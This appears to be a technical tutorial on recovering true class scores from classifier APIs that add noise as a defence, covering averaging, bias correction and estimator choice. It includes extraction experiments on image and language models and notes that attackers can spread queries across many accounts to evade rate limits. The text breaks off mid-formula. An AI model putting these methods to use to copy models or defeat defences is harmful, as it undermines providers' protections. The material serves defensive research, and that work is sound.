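# Recovering true class scores from randomly perturbed model outputs

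## Class scores and the reasons for adding noise to them

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, to one of a fixed set of classes. It usually computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Many companies that sell access to a classifier over the internet return these class scores along with the chosen class. The scores help honest users, but they also help attackers copy the model, find out whose data it was trained on, or build inputs that fool it.

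Researchers have therefore proposed that services alter the scores before returning them, often by adding random noise. But a user who repeats a query and averages the answers, or who knows the distribution of the noise, can sometimes recover the true scores, which are those the model computed before the defence altered them. Whether this succeeds, and how many queries it takes, depends largely on how the service draws the noise and where it adds it.

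### From an input to a confidence vector

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes ends in a layer that produces K raw numbers, the logits, written here as z₁, z₂ and so on. Logits can take any value, negative ones included. To turn them into something that reads like a set of probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

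cᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The result is the confidence vector, which contains K non-negative numbers that sum to one and have the same ranking as the logits.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, produces the logits (2, 1, 0) for an input. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to about 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives confidences of about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), so the classifier predicts A.

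Logits of (12, 11, 10) would give exactly the same confidences, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the division. The confidences therefore determine only the differences between logits. Anyone with the exact confidence vector can calculate these differences, because the logarithm of the ratio of two confidences equals the difference between their logits. For example, ln(0.665/0.245) is 1, up to rounding. An attacker doesn't need to know the constant to predict what the model will answer.

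Customers see none of this machinery. They send an input through a query interface, or API, and receive a short structured answer. AWS's *ClassifyDocument*, the reference page for Amazon's document classifier, describes an answer that gives a name and a score for each of several mutually exclusive classes. In a sample answer from AWS for a one-page PDF, two classes have scores of about 0.396 and 0.276. The scores are printed to sixteen or seventeen decimal places, though the digits look like four-place numbers stored in single precision. Other interfaces return less. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models*, a single-label image model returns one label with its score, and the customer sets the minimum score for accepting the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Caliber* that language-model services expose the log-probabilities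 (logarithms of the confidences) of the top few candidates.

### What attackers do with scores

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and trains a copy, the surrogate, on its answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can take far fewer queries when the model returns class scores. For a logistic regression with d input features, each exact confidence score gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 random queries generally determine the model. The paper's attacks on several kinds of model needed up to a hundred times as many queries when they used only class labels.

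Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. It exploits overfitting, which tends to make a model more confident on records it has seen. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method, in which the attacker trains a second classifier to label a confidence vector "member" or "non-member". If the model diagnoses a disease, membership alone may reveal a person's health condition.

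An attacker can use class scores to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool the model. The attacker makes a small random change to an input and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) states that the best such attacks need a few dozen queries, compared with thousands for attacks that use only the label.

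### Perturbation mechanisms

A perturbation mechanism is the rule that turns the true scores into the answer the service returns. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, count output perturbation among the standard tools of service providers. A provider can also add randomness to the input, the model's parameters or its intermediate layers, but an output mechanism has the practical advantage that the provider can attach it to a finished model without retraining.

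Anyone trying to undo a mechanism most needs to know what happens when the same input is submitted twice. With fresh noise, the service draws new noise for every query, so the two answers differ. With fixed noise, it draws once per input, for instance by computing the random seed from the input, so the two answers are identical. A deterministic distortion uses no noise. Rounding is the simplest example, and returning only the top class is the most drastic. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lists both, along with the reverse sigmoid, a fixed formula that moves the confidences away from their true values.

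A user who only repeats a query cannot tell fixed noise from deterministic distortion. The difference shows when the user sends two slightly different inputs with practically the same true scores. Rounding will nearly always return the same scores for both, whereas noise seeded by the input is drawn independently for each.

Mechanisms also differ in what they change. Wang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the logits before the softmax. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random factor, which changes the confidences but not the predicted class. Jia and colleagues add a computed vector to the confidences, with a probability that depends on the input. In another design, several models each vote for a class, and the service adds noise to the vote counts and returns only the class with the highest noisy count. This is called a noisy argmax, a term that also covers adding noise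 to scores and returning only the top class.

A service could protect its scores completely by returning garbage, so designers usually accept some constraints on behalf of the customer. Tang and colleagues state the common ones precisely:

- The top class after perturbation must be the top class before it.
- The answer must be a valid confidence vector, with no negative entries and a sum of one.
- The distortion, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the confidences (the ℓ1 distance), must not exceed a budget ε. Two valid confidence vectors can never be more than 2 apart on this measure.

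In the three-class example, rounding to one decimal place changes (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a distortion of about 0.09 that leaves A as the top class. Returning only the top class is equivalent to returning (1, 0, 0), which also keeps A on top but has a distortion of about 0.67.

Some designs relax these constraints. Jia and colleagues require the top class to stay the same, arguing that losing even 1% of label accuracy may be intolerable in finance or healthcare, but they bound the expected distortion rather than the distortion of each answer. Wang and colleagues deliberately allow the top class to change. Their mechanism lowers the accuracy of the answers to a chosen level, and they intend it only for accounts that a detector has already flagged as suspicious.

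### The running example with noise

Suppose the service protects the three-class model by adding independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to each of the logits (2, 1, 0) before applying the softmax. It draws new noise for each query. If the noise for one query is (0.5, −0.3, −0.4), the noisy logits are (2.5, 0.7, −0.4) and the answer is about (0.82, 0.14, 0.05). If the noise for the next query is (−0.6, 0.7, 0.2), the noisy logits are (1.4, 1.7, 0.2) and the answer is about (0.38, 0.51, 0.11), so the top class changes from A to B.

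The noise is large for this input. The logits of A and B differ by 1, while the difference between two independent noise terms has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so B overtakes A in about 24% of answers. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that the top class remains the top class. It also accounts for C, and gives about 73% for these logits. The softmax makes every answer a valid confidence vector, but the mechanism does not guarantee that the top class stays the same, and it sets no limit on the distortion below the maximum of 2.

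If the service had added the noise directly to the confidences instead, a standard deviation of only 0.1 would have pushed the entry 0.090 below zero in almost one answer in five, and the service would have had to clip and rescale the result. Clipping and rescaling change the average of the answers, which matters to anyone trying to recover the true scores by averaging.

### An attacker who knows the defence

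An attacker who doesn't know about the noise will treat the answer (0.38, 0.51, 0.11) as the true scores and train a surrogate on it. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. In the running example, this attacker knows that Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is added before the softmax, but doesn't know the individual draws.

Tang and colleagues describe the attack in two steps. The attacker first uses a recovery function to estimate the true scores from the answers received, then trains the surrogate on the estimates. The naive attacker's recovery function returns each answer unchanged. A recovery function can be any procedure, from a plain average to a neural network trained on pairs of true and perturbed scores.

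Granting the attacker this much knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small secret is public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and require that the defender can easily replace any secret and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Noise drawn afresh for each output meets both requirements, provided the defence still holds when the noise distribution is public. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who can predict the correct output for one input can subtract it from the service's answer to learn the vector.

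The catalogue of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of defences against adversarial examples that their designers tested on weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. Testing against a naive attacker can show that a defence is bad, but gives very little evidence that it is good.

The number of queries an attacker can make is a separate assumption. Tang and colleagues set no limit, which is the cautious choice for a defender, but real attackers have to pay for queries. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models whose owners charged for access. At that rate, querying 50,000 images costs $25 for one query each and $250 for ten queries each. Much of the protection that noise offers comes from multiplying the attacker's costs in this way.

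### Recovering scores, copying a model, exposing a record

Discussions of noisy outputs often run together three goals that call for different evidence.

Recovering the class scores of one input is a statistical estimation problem. The goal is to estimate a short list of numbers, (2, 1, 0) in the running example, and an estimate is judged by its distance from the true scores. The natural approach is to query the model repeatedly on the same input.

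An attacker training a surrogate wants it to agree with the original model on new inputs, and may achieve this without knowing the true scores of any single input. Wang and colleagues state that their lower bound on the effort needed to recover one input's logits does not apply to extraction, because a surrogate pools information across thousands of different inputs and so smooths out part of the noise. With a fixed number of queries, repetition can even make the surrogate worse, because querying every input m times leaves only one m-th as many distinct inputs to learn from. In an experiment in *CREDIT* (2026), a paper on proving ownership of copied models, the surrogate's accuracy collapsed as m grew. An attacker who can pay for repeated queries without reducing the number of distinct inputs does not face this trade-off.

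Learning about a training record is a different goal, because it concerns the data used to train the model. Even exact scores may reveal almost nothing about a record if the model treats its training records much like any others. NIST notes that researchers have built membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in the training data, using only the predicted labels. A defence may therefore hide the true scores or protect membership without doing both. Differential privacy, the best-known formal guarantee in this area, bounds how much the distribution of a system's outputs can change when one protected unit, usually a training record, changes.

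## Averaging repeated answers when the noise is fresh

When each answer has fresh noise, an attacker can send the same input many times and average the answers. Averaging doesn't change the true scores, which are the same in every answer, but the noise terms differ and partly cancel. A short calculation gives the number of queries needed.

### The error that remains after M answers

Suppose first that the service returns the noisy logits themselves. The m-th answer for one class is z + εₘ, where z is the true logit and εₘ is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The average of M answers is

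ȳ = z + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_M) / M

Because the noise has mean zero, ȳ equals z on average. The M noise terms are independent, so their variances add, and their sum has variance Mσ². Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M², which leaves an error variance of σ²/M. Its square root, σ/√M, is the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in ȳ.

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many. In the running example, where σ is 1, averaging 100 queries reduces the standard error of a logit from 1 to 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000 queries in total. The attacker doesn't have to know σ in advance, because they can estimate it from the spread of the answers.

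Most services return confidences instead of logits, so the attacker first takes logarithms to turn the ratios of confidences back into differences between noisy logits. In the two sample answers worked out earlier, the noisy logits of A and B differ by 1.8 and by −0.3, which average to 0.75, against a true difference of 1. Each difference contains two noise terms, so its average has a standard error of σ√(2/M). (Averaging the confidences directly is simpler but gives a biased result, for reasons that belong with the noise distribution in the next section.)

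An attacker who only wants to know which of two classes has the higher score needs less precision. If the true logits differ by g and the noise is Gaussian, the averaged difference is Gaussian with mean g and variance 2σ²/M. It has the wrong sign with probability

Φ(−g√M / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With g and σ both equal to 1, as for classes A and B, this is Φ(−√M/√2).

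| Answers averaged (M) | Standard error of one logit | Standard error of the A–B difference | Chance of ranking B above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 7.9% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | less than one in a trillion |

Ranking two classes reliably takes far more answers when their logits are closer. If the logits of A and B were 0.1 apart instead of 1, the attacker would need 1,600 answers instead of 16 to reduce the chance of a wrong ranking to 0.2%.

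The σ²/M law requires the noise to have zero mean and finite variance and to be independent between answers, but the noise need not be Gaussian. Independence is the condition a defender can most easily remove. If the noise in any two answers has correlation r, the error variance becomes σ²(r + (1 − r)/M), which stays at or above rσ² however many answers the attacker collects. With r = 0.1 and σ = 1, the standard error levels off at about 0.32.

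### Whether a cleverer recovery function could do better

Averaging is the simplest recovery function, and a more elaborate one might extract more from the same M answers. Wang and colleagues prove in *Caliber* that, for fresh Gaussian noise, none can do so in the worst case. Let ẑ be any estimate of the K true logits that an attacker computes from M answers to one input. Then

sup_z (1/K) E‖ẑ − z‖² ≥ σ²/M

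For every recovery function, there are true logits z that make the expected squared error per class at least σ²/M or arbitrarily close to it. The plain average has an error of exactly σ²/M for every z, so it attains this bound, which makes it a minimax estimator.

The first of the proof's two ideas is that the average is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information about z in the answers. The only other information in the answers is their deviations from the average, and the distribution of those deviations does not depend on z. The problem therefore reduces to estimating z from a single Gaussian observation with variance σ²/M.

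A recovery function's worst-case error is at least as large as its average error over any distribution of true logits. Suppose the true logits come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ. The best estimate is then the average of the answers pulled slightly towards 0, and its expected squared error per class is ρ²σ²/(Mρ² + σ²). For σ = 1 and M = 16, this is 0.0588 when ρ = 1 and just under 0.0625 when ρ = 10. As ρ grows, the error approaches σ²/M, which is 0.0625 here, so no recovery function can have a worst-case error below σ²/M.

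The average is a sufficient statistic because the noise is Gaussian. With other distributions, an attacker who knows the shape of the noise can sometimes do much better than averaging. The bound also covers the worst case over all possible logits, but a real attacker knows roughly how large logits tend to be. That knowledge mostly helps an attacker who makes few repeats. In the calculation above with ρ = 1, it halves the error variance at M = 1 but removes only about 6% of it at M = 16.

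### Copying a classifier with up to sixteen queries per image

To test the averaging attack, Wang and colleagues first needed a way to choose the noise level, because the same σ lowers accuracy by very different amounts in different models. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, noise with σ = 2.50 lowers the accuracy of the network ResNet-20 from 66.7% to about 50%. Another network, RepVGG-A2, starts at 75.2% and needs σ = 4.11 to fall as far.

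Their solution is to measure the noise against the model's typical margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest logit. They take the median margin S over a validation set and define the noise intensity as v = σ²/S². They also rescale accuracy so that it equals 1 without noise and 0 at the level of random guessing. The rescaled accuracy Ã then follows an S-shaped curve:

Ã(v) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v/v₅₀)ᵖ)

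Here c is a small floor on accuracy, p sets the steepness, and v₅₀ is the intensity at which accuracy has fallen halfway to the floor. After fitting these three constants, the provider can solve the equation for the noise that produces a chosen accuracy. With a separate fit for each model, the measured accuracy differed from the target by 1.1% on average over 25 combinations of image model and dataset, and by 5.0% at worst. Fitting a single curve for all the models on a task takes less work, but the error was about 8% on CIFAR-100.

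The curve also shows how much averaging helps an attacker. The error in an average of M Gaussian answers is Gaussian with variance σ²/M, so averaging has the same effect as querying a service with noise intensity v/M. Accuracy hardly changes at low intensities, so an attacker can stop well before the noise is gone. Reaching a usable intensity v_use takes at least v/v_use queries per input.

For the attack, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, on 25,000 CIFAR-100 images. This network was the teacher, the model under attack, and was 64.0% accurate without noise. They set the noise so that the teacher kept 75% of that accuracy. The attacker had the other 25,000 training images without their labels, sent each one M times, averaged the answers and trained a surrogate ResNet-110 on the averages. Without any defence, the surrogate reached 60.5% accuracy.

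| Queries per image (M) | Total queries | Surrogate accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 50.0% | – |
| 2 | 50,000 | 54.3% | 41% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 56.9% | 66% |
| 8 | 200,000 | 59.2% | 88% |
| 16 | 400,000 | 60.4% | 99% |

Three surrogates trained on single noisy answers in this configuration scored 50.0%, 50.2% and 50.3%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. At 16 queries per image, the defence had in effect stopped working, though it had multiplied the attacker's bill by 16, from $12.50 to $200 at Google's 2016 minimum price. With fixed noise, the surrogate scored 50.3% at 16 queries per image.

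They also tried a service that adds the noise internally and returns only the top class. The attacker can't average labels but can take a majority vote. With one query per image, 47.3% of the labels were correct and the surrogate reached 44.9%. With 64 queries per image, voting raised the share of correct labels to 63.1%, close to the clean teacher's 64.0%, but the surrogate reached only 56.0%, compared with 60.5% for one trained on labels without noise. Four noisy confidence vectors per image produced a slightly better surrogate than 64 noisy labels. Hiding the scores made repetition much less efficient, but it also means every customer of such a service sees the wrong labels.

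The repetition experiments cover one image classifier at one noise setting. For language models, Wang and colleagues tested only single answers.

### From one input to a whole model

The bound of σ²/M applies to a single input, but a surrogate learns from the answers to many inputs. Because the noise in those answers is independent, much of it cancels when training fits one set of parameters to all of them.

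A linear model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the true logit is a linear function of the input with d unknown parameters, and the attacker fits it by least squares to one noisy answer for each of n inputs. The average error variance of the fitted logits at those inputs is dσ²/n. With 100 parameters and 25,000 inputs, this is 0.004σ². An attacker who averaged the answers to each input separately would need 250 answers per input to match it.

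Repeating queries does not reduce the error here. If the attacker uses the same 25,000 queries on 2,500 inputs, ten times each, every averaged answer has a tenth of the noise variance, but there are a tenth as many answers, so the error is again 0.004σ². *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that the usual strategies for choosing queries in regression already tolerate noise, so repeating queries to remove it is unnecessary.

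Deep networks are far more flexible than linear models and can fit some of the noise, so less of it cancels out. In Wang and colleagues' main extraction experiment, again at the 75% setting, the noise lowered the teacher's accuracy by 16.8 points, from 64.0% to 47.2%. Three surrogates with different architectures, each trained on one noisy answer per image, were 8.6 to 10.8 points less accurate than copies of the undefended teacher. Training therefore removed roughly 40% of the accuracy loss without repeating any queries, and all three surrogates were more accurate than the noisy teacher.

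The same experiment on language models went better for the defender. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that scored 72.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The attacker used its answers to 12,042 questions to improve three smaller Qwen models, the students. Without noise, the students gained 3.1 to 7.0 points. At the 75% setting, the two larger students ended slightly below their starting accuracy, while the smallest still gained 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues caution that the smaller differences in these results are within sampling error.

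When the total number of queries is fixed, repetition can greatly reduce the surrogate's accuracy. In the *CREDIT* experiment, querying each input twice instead of once lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 51.3%, and querying it ten times lowered it to 17.2%. This does not justify *CREDIT*'s broader claim that averaging attacks are "inherently inefficient and economically impractical". The experiment didn't test an attacker who could buy more queries. It also didn't train a surrogate on the same shrinking sets without noise, which would have separated the effect of losing inputs from the benefit of averaging. In addition, it added noise to the model's embeddings, an internal representation, rather than to the logits. Wang and colleagues' results cover the other situation, in which the attacker runs out of images before running out of money and repetition helps.

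### What theory can say about the cost of extraction

Wang and colleagues describe finding a lower limit on the number of queries needed for extraction as an open problem. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that the number needed for complete extraction is unknown for many classes of model, though partial results exist.

An upper limit comes from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who study services that return one of two labels. Suppose an attack needs q correct labels, and the defence returns a wrong label with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half for every input. The attacker can repeat each query and take the most frequent answer. To get all q labels right except with probability δ, it is enough to multiply the number of queries by

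8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ)

For ρ = 0.24, q = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the factor is about 290. The constant overstates how many queries an attacker needs, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to more efficient algorithms for some kinds of model. The multiplier grows only with the logarithm of q, which matters more than its exact value. The argument fails if the defence gives the wrong label at least half the time on some inputs, so they recommend noise that depends on the input.

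Lower limits exist for some broad classes of function. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) prove one in a statistical framework published in a journal in 2026 as *Model privacy*. In their setting, the service returns a single number, which is the value of a function of d input features plus a perturbation. They measure harm to honest users by the mean squared perturbation, which is σ² for independent noise, and protection by the worst-case mean squared error ε of the attacker's best copy.

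They show that for Lipschitz functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input moves, n answers with independent Gaussian noise leave an error of order (σ²/n)^(2/(d+2)), provided the noise isn't vanishingly small. No choice of queries or learning algorithm improves on this order. Without noise, the error is of order n^(−2/d).

Solving both expressions for n shows that an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) queries without noise and σ²/ε times as many with it. That factor is also the number of repeats needed to reduce the error variance at a single input to ε. So for functions in this class, an attacker who picks the inputs for a noise-free attack and averages σ²/ε answers at each one does as well as possible, up to a constant factor. Pooling across inputs, which helped so much in the linear case, saves at most a constant factor in queries in the worst case here.

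However, the result has little bearing on actual image classifiers. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values. With d that large, the formula gives an astronomical number of queries even without noise, whereas a real attacker got a usable copy from 25,000. The class includes functions much more irregular than any that a trained network computes. We still lack a lower limit for the kinds of networks people deploy.

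Wang, Yang and Ding compare how independent noise affects honest users and attackers. An honest user gets an error of σ² in every answer, while the error of the attacker's copy shrinks towards zero as the number of queries, n, grows. For a linear model, it shrinks in proportion to σ²/n.

Their experiments support this. When the service protected a simple quadratic function, independent noise about as strong as the signal hardly hindered an attacker who fitted polynomials. They also used between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to attack a hate-speech detector trained on a dataset of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Here the counterpart of independent noise was a defence that randomly shuffled the entries of the confidence vector in some answers, and the attacker rebuilt the detector about as well as with no defence.

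One argument is that perturbations must depend on one another across queries to be effective, which means the noise is no longer fresh. If the noise's correlation decays slowly, as the distance between queries to the power −γ for some γ between 0 and 1, the attacker's error has an extra term of order σ²n^(−γ), which can shrink much more slowly than the error under independent noise.

### A higher price for the attacker

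Designers of defences have largely accepted these limits. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, a defence that changes the scores by a deterministic rule, write that any defence with new randomness for every query is "invertible by repetition". For a single input and noise with a known mean that is correct, but it leaves out the price, which is the whole of what fresh noise offers. Wang and colleagues describe their own mechanism as "a cost-amplification mechanism, not a denial one", and recommend combining it with monitoring or rate limits that cap the number of repeats. (Differential privacy puts a similar cap into the guarantee itself, by charging every answer to a privacy budget.)

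How well a cap works depends on whether the provider can tell which queries belong to the same attacker. An attacker can average answers for the same input across many accounts just as well as within one. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of campaigns to copy its Claude models that used about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, but the total is 40 times the number of queries that undid the noise in the CIFAR-100 experiment. *Caliber* adds noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged, so an attacker can get the true scores from any unflagged account without averaging.

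## Using the known noise distribution

Plain averaging relies only on the noise having a mean of zero. An attacker who knows the whole distribution can correct averages that converge to the wrong value. For some kinds of noise, the attacker can also replace the average with an estimator that needs far fewer queries.

### Averages that settle on the wrong value

The average of many answers approaches the mechanism's expected output, which equals the true score if the service adds zero-mean noise and returns the result unchanged. But a service that adds noise to confidences also has to correct any negative values.

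Suppose a class has a true confidence q of 0.01, and the service adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 and replaces negative results with zero. This clips about 46% of the answers. Clipping removes much of the downward noise and leaves the upward noise alone, so the average approaches

h(q) = q Φ(q/σ) + σ φ(q/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density. For q = 0.01 this is about 0.045, and further queries only bring the average closer to 0.045. An attacker who knows σ can calculate h for every possible q and read the curve backwards, from an average of 0.045 to a true confidence of 0.01.

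Similar formulas exist for Laplace noise, which is standard in differential privacy and has a sharply peaked density that falls off exponentially on both sides. *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (McGlinchey and Mason, 2021) shows that clipping at zero raises the average by (b/2)e^(−q/b), where b is the scale of the noise. If the service instead redraws the noise until the result is non-negative, the bias is (q + b)/(2e^(q/b) − 1). For q = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the biases are about 0.031 with clipping and 0.062 with redrawing.

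They also prove that no square-integrable rule for turning Laplace-noised answers into non-negative ones is unbiased for every q. This constrains the service, but an attacker can still correct the average afterwards. Honest analysts make such corrections too. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates the clipping bias exactly and removes it, which allows tighter clipping and therefore less noise.

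The average output h(q) determines the true score q uniquely if h always increases with q. For clipping at zero, the slope of h is the probability that an output is not clipped. With symmetric noise and a non-negative q, this probability is at least one half, so each average corresponds to one true score, and inverting h at most roughly doubles a small error in the average.

In the example, an attacker needs about 131 answers to estimate q with a standard error of 0.01, compared with 100 without clipping. A maximum-likelihood fit, which uses the number of zeros as well as the sizes of the other answers, needs about 119. The median needs no correction, because clipping doesn't change the order of the answers, but it takes about 157 answers.

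Inversion works badly where the curve is nearly flat. If the service removed minus signs instead of clipping, the slope at q = 0.01 would be only 0.08, and the same precision would take about 5,800 answers. If it did this to logits, which can be negative, inversion also could not distinguish z from −z.

### What renormalisation adds

After clipping, the confidences no longer sum to one, and restoring the sum makes the average for each class depend on all the others. Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto (2020), in *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy*, prove that moving noisy values to the nearest point with the right sum does not alone add bias if the noise is symmetric, because every noise vector has an equally likely mirror image and the two errors cancel. The bias comes from requiring that no entry be negative.

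If the service clips first and then subtracts an equal share of the excess from each entry, the bias from clipping spreads to the other entries. According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), a sum constraint makes each entry's bias depend on how its earlier bias compares with the other entries' biases. In the running example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the confidences (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), clipping alone gives averages of about (0.665, 0.245, 0.100). Subtracting equal shares then gives (0.662, 0.242, 0.097), so A's average is now too low, although the service almost never clips A.

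Dividing by the sum can have a much larger effect when there are many classes. Suppose the top class has a confidence of 0.9 and 99 others share the remaining 0.1. With the same noise, each of the 99 averages about 0.04 after clipping, so they add up to about 4. Division then reduces the top class's average to about 0.19.

An attacker can still simulate the mechanism for candidate confidence vectors and look for one whose expected output matches the averages. But the attacker must solve for all the classes at once, and a rising curve for each class separately no longer guarantees a unique solution.

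### Averaging on the scale where the service added the noise

The softmax creates a bias even without clipping. In the original running example, with Gaussian noise on the logits, the average confidences approach about (0.60, 0.28, 0.12), whereas the true scores are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). An attacker who averages the confidences before taking logarithms would conclude that A leads B by 0.75 and B leads C by 0.83, when both gaps are 1.

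Taking logarithms first, as in the previous section, avoids the problem. The logarithm of the ratio of two confidences (the log-ratio) is the true gap plus the difference of two zero-mean noise terms, so its average is unbiased. The two sample answers gave an average gap of 0.75 between A and B. Their log-ratios of B to C are 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.3. Setting the logit of C to 0 gives estimated logits of (2.05, 1.3, 0) and confidences of about (0.62, 0.30, 0.08).

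Two answers leave a lot of noise, and log-ratios show their advantage only with more answers. After about 32, the standard error of an averaged gap falls to 0.25, the same size as the other method's bias in the A–B gap. More answers reduce the standard error further but leave the bias unchanged.

The method fails if the service rounds small confidences to zero, because zero has no logarithm. The attacker can then average the confidences and search for the logits that would produce those averages. Without rounding, this search has only one solution, up to adding the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax. The solution is unique because the expected confidences are the gradient of a function that is strictly convex in every other direction. Rounding can make the averages less sensitive to the logits, so small differences between logits may not be recoverable.

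If the service adds noise to the confidences, the attacker should average the confidences directly, because taking logarithms first would create a bias. The choice matters most for multiplicative noise. McGlinchey and Mason consider a mechanism that multiplies a positive number by e^L, where L is Laplace noise with scale b. If b is 1 or more, the expected output is infinite, so the plain average does not converge. The average of the logarithms still converges to the logarithm of the true value at the usual rate.

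### Mean, median and midrange

With the bias removed, the attacker knows the distribution of the answers except for its position. Statisticians call the remaining problem location estimation. Gupta, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-Sample Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Location*, review the classical theory, in which the best method for large M is maximum likelihood. It picks the true score that makes the observed answers most probable, and its error variance approaches 1/(M·I), where

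I = ∫ f′(x)² / f(x) dx

is the Fisher information of the noise density f. The Fisher information is never below 1/σ², the value for Gaussian noise. So at a given variance, no noise is harder to remove by repetition than Gaussian noise, at least when the attacker has many answers.

The table compares three estimators on 100 answers, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The midrange is halfway between the smallest and largest answers.

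| Noise | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the median | Standard error of the midrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Laplace | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

For Laplace noise, the median is the maximum-likelihood estimator. Gupta, Lee and Price (2023), in *Finite-Sample Symmetric Mean Estimation with Fisher Information Rate*, point out that the median has half the variance of the mean when the number of answers, M, is large, so the attacker needs half as many answers for the same accuracy. With 100 answers, the median's variance is still a little more than half the mean's.

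The median's advantage over the mean can disappear if the service adds Laplace noise to the logits and returns confidences. The log-ratio of two confidences then contains the difference of two Laplace terms. This difference has a less sharply peaked distribution than a single Laplace term, and its median has the same asymptotic variance as its mean. To do better, the attacker has to fit all the classes jointly.

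Uniform noise is much weaker against an attacker who knows its shape. If the noise lies between −r and r, the standard error of the midrange is

r √(2 / ((M + 1)(M + 2)))

which shrinks like 1/M, whereas that of the mean shrinks like 1/√M. With r = 1 and M = 100, the midrange has a standard error of about 0.014 and the mean 0.058. The mean would need about 1,700 answers to match the midrange.

Suppose the noise is uniform between -r and r. With r = 1, an answer of 1.3 proves that the true score is at least 0.3, because the noise can't exceed 1. After M answers, the true score must lie between the largest answer minus r and the smallest answer plus r. The expected width of this interval is 4r/(M + 1), or about 0.04 for 100 answers with r = 1. The interval shrinks quickly because uniform noise often lands close to its limits.

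How much an attacker gains from the edges depends on how abruptly the density ends. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Adaptive Location Estimation via Multiscale Mid-Summaries*, give the best possible rates for several shapes:

- Gaussian and Laplace noise have no edges, and the error shrinks like 1/√M.
- A triangular density falls to zero in a straight line, and the error shrinks like 1/√(M log M), which is only slightly faster.
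- A semicircular density falls more steeply at its ends, and the error shrinks like M^(−2/3).
- A uniform density drops from its full height to zero, and the error shrinks like 1/M.

The softmax also hides most of this leak. If the service adds uniform noise to the logits and returns confidences, the noise in a log-ratio is the difference of two uniform terms, which has a triangular distribution. An attacker working with one log-ratio therefore gains little over averaging. The 1/M rate applies when the service adds the noise directly to the number it returns.

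Cutting off the tails of Gaussian noise also creates edges, but they matter less. If the service cuts the noise at three standard deviations, the density at the edge is so low that the midrange becomes more accurate than the mean only after roughly 25,000 answers.

A service that leaves some answers unchanged protects the true score even less. Gupta, Lee and Price give the example of noise that is exactly zero with a small probability and otherwise Gaussian. Two identical answers to the same query then reveal the true value, because continuous noise practically never repeats. If 5% of answers carry no noise, 100 repeated queries produce at least two such answers with a probability of about 96%. The method assumes that the service returns enough decimal places to rule out accidental matches.

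### Noise whose size depends on the true scores

Some defences vary the amount of noise from one input to another. Forough and Haddadi (2026), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, propose DynaNoise, which adds more noise when the model is more confident, because high confidence can reveal that a record was in the training data. It first calculates the entropy of the true confidence vector, H = −Σ cᵢ ln cᵢ, which is low when one class dominates. It then calculates a risk score and sets the noise variance accordingly:

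R = 1 − H / ln K

σ² = σ₀²(1 + λR)

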